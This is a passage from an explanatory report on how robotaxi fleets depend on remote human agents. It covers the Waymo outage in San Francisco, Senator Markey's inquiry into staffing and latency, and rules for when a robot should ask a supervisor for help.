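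- At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The first figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars, since it equals half of the fleet of about 3,000 that Waymo reported two months later for all its US cities.

It is also unclear how many cars stopped because of the backlog. The outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Answering requests one by one may not clear such a jam, because the agents have to free the cars in the right order.

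Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because the software determined how often the cars requested confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. It first responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

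### How often cars ask, and how fast people answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies for details of their remote assistance. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

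According to the companies' letters, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Agents answered requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolved most requests themselves before an agent replied.

An average response time of a few seconds is a poor guide to delays during a power cut, when many cars send the same request at once. Suppose, with invented demand figures, that 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If the fleet normally sends 150 requests a minute, the agents can handle only 60 more, and a burst of 600 extra requests would take ten minutes to clear. If normal demand were half as high, the same burst would clear in less than five minutes, so avoiding unnecessary requests on ordinary days also reduces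 delays in an emergency.

Markey's office is concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo puts the median at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. When advice takes seconds to give, that tenth of a second matters much less than waiting for a free agent. Latency matters more when a person drives the car remotely, which Tesla allows as a last resort at up to 16 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

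A quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car did not reject the bad advice, although Waymo's cars can do so.

### Putting readiness into the switching rule

Most switching rules described so far assume that someone will answer a request. In the object-collection experiments, every request earned 1 point, so the robot had reason to try a hard object only if its chance of being left alone was above 80%.

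Suppose instead that the supervisor answers in time only half the time, and a late answer earns nothing. Asking is then worth half as much, and the threshold for trying falls to 40%. In the first of those experiments, people with low trust left the robot alone on 43% of hard objects. The robot would ask these people for help under the original rule but not under the revised one.

The revised rule makes sense for groceries, where a failure does little harm. In a dangerous task, when help is late, the robot has reason to choose a third option, such as slowing down or stopping, instead of taking the risk alone. A robot in the Clemson system has such an option because it can keep to its own plan if nobody answers, but the Uber car had none once its software had suppressed braking.

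Stopping can also be harmful, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows. The harm depends on where the robot stops and how many others stop at the same time, so a fleet operator cannot treat each request separately. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, takes cars out of service, adds agents or moves work to another centre. These measures can keep a queue from forming if the company reacts fast enough to a sudden event.

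A system with many agents could estimate the chance of a timely answer from the length of the queue and recent response times. With a single supervisor, it could use her gaze, her current task and how quickly she answered earlier requests. A trust estimate might still help predict whether she will accept the robot's proposal, but she has to notice the request first.
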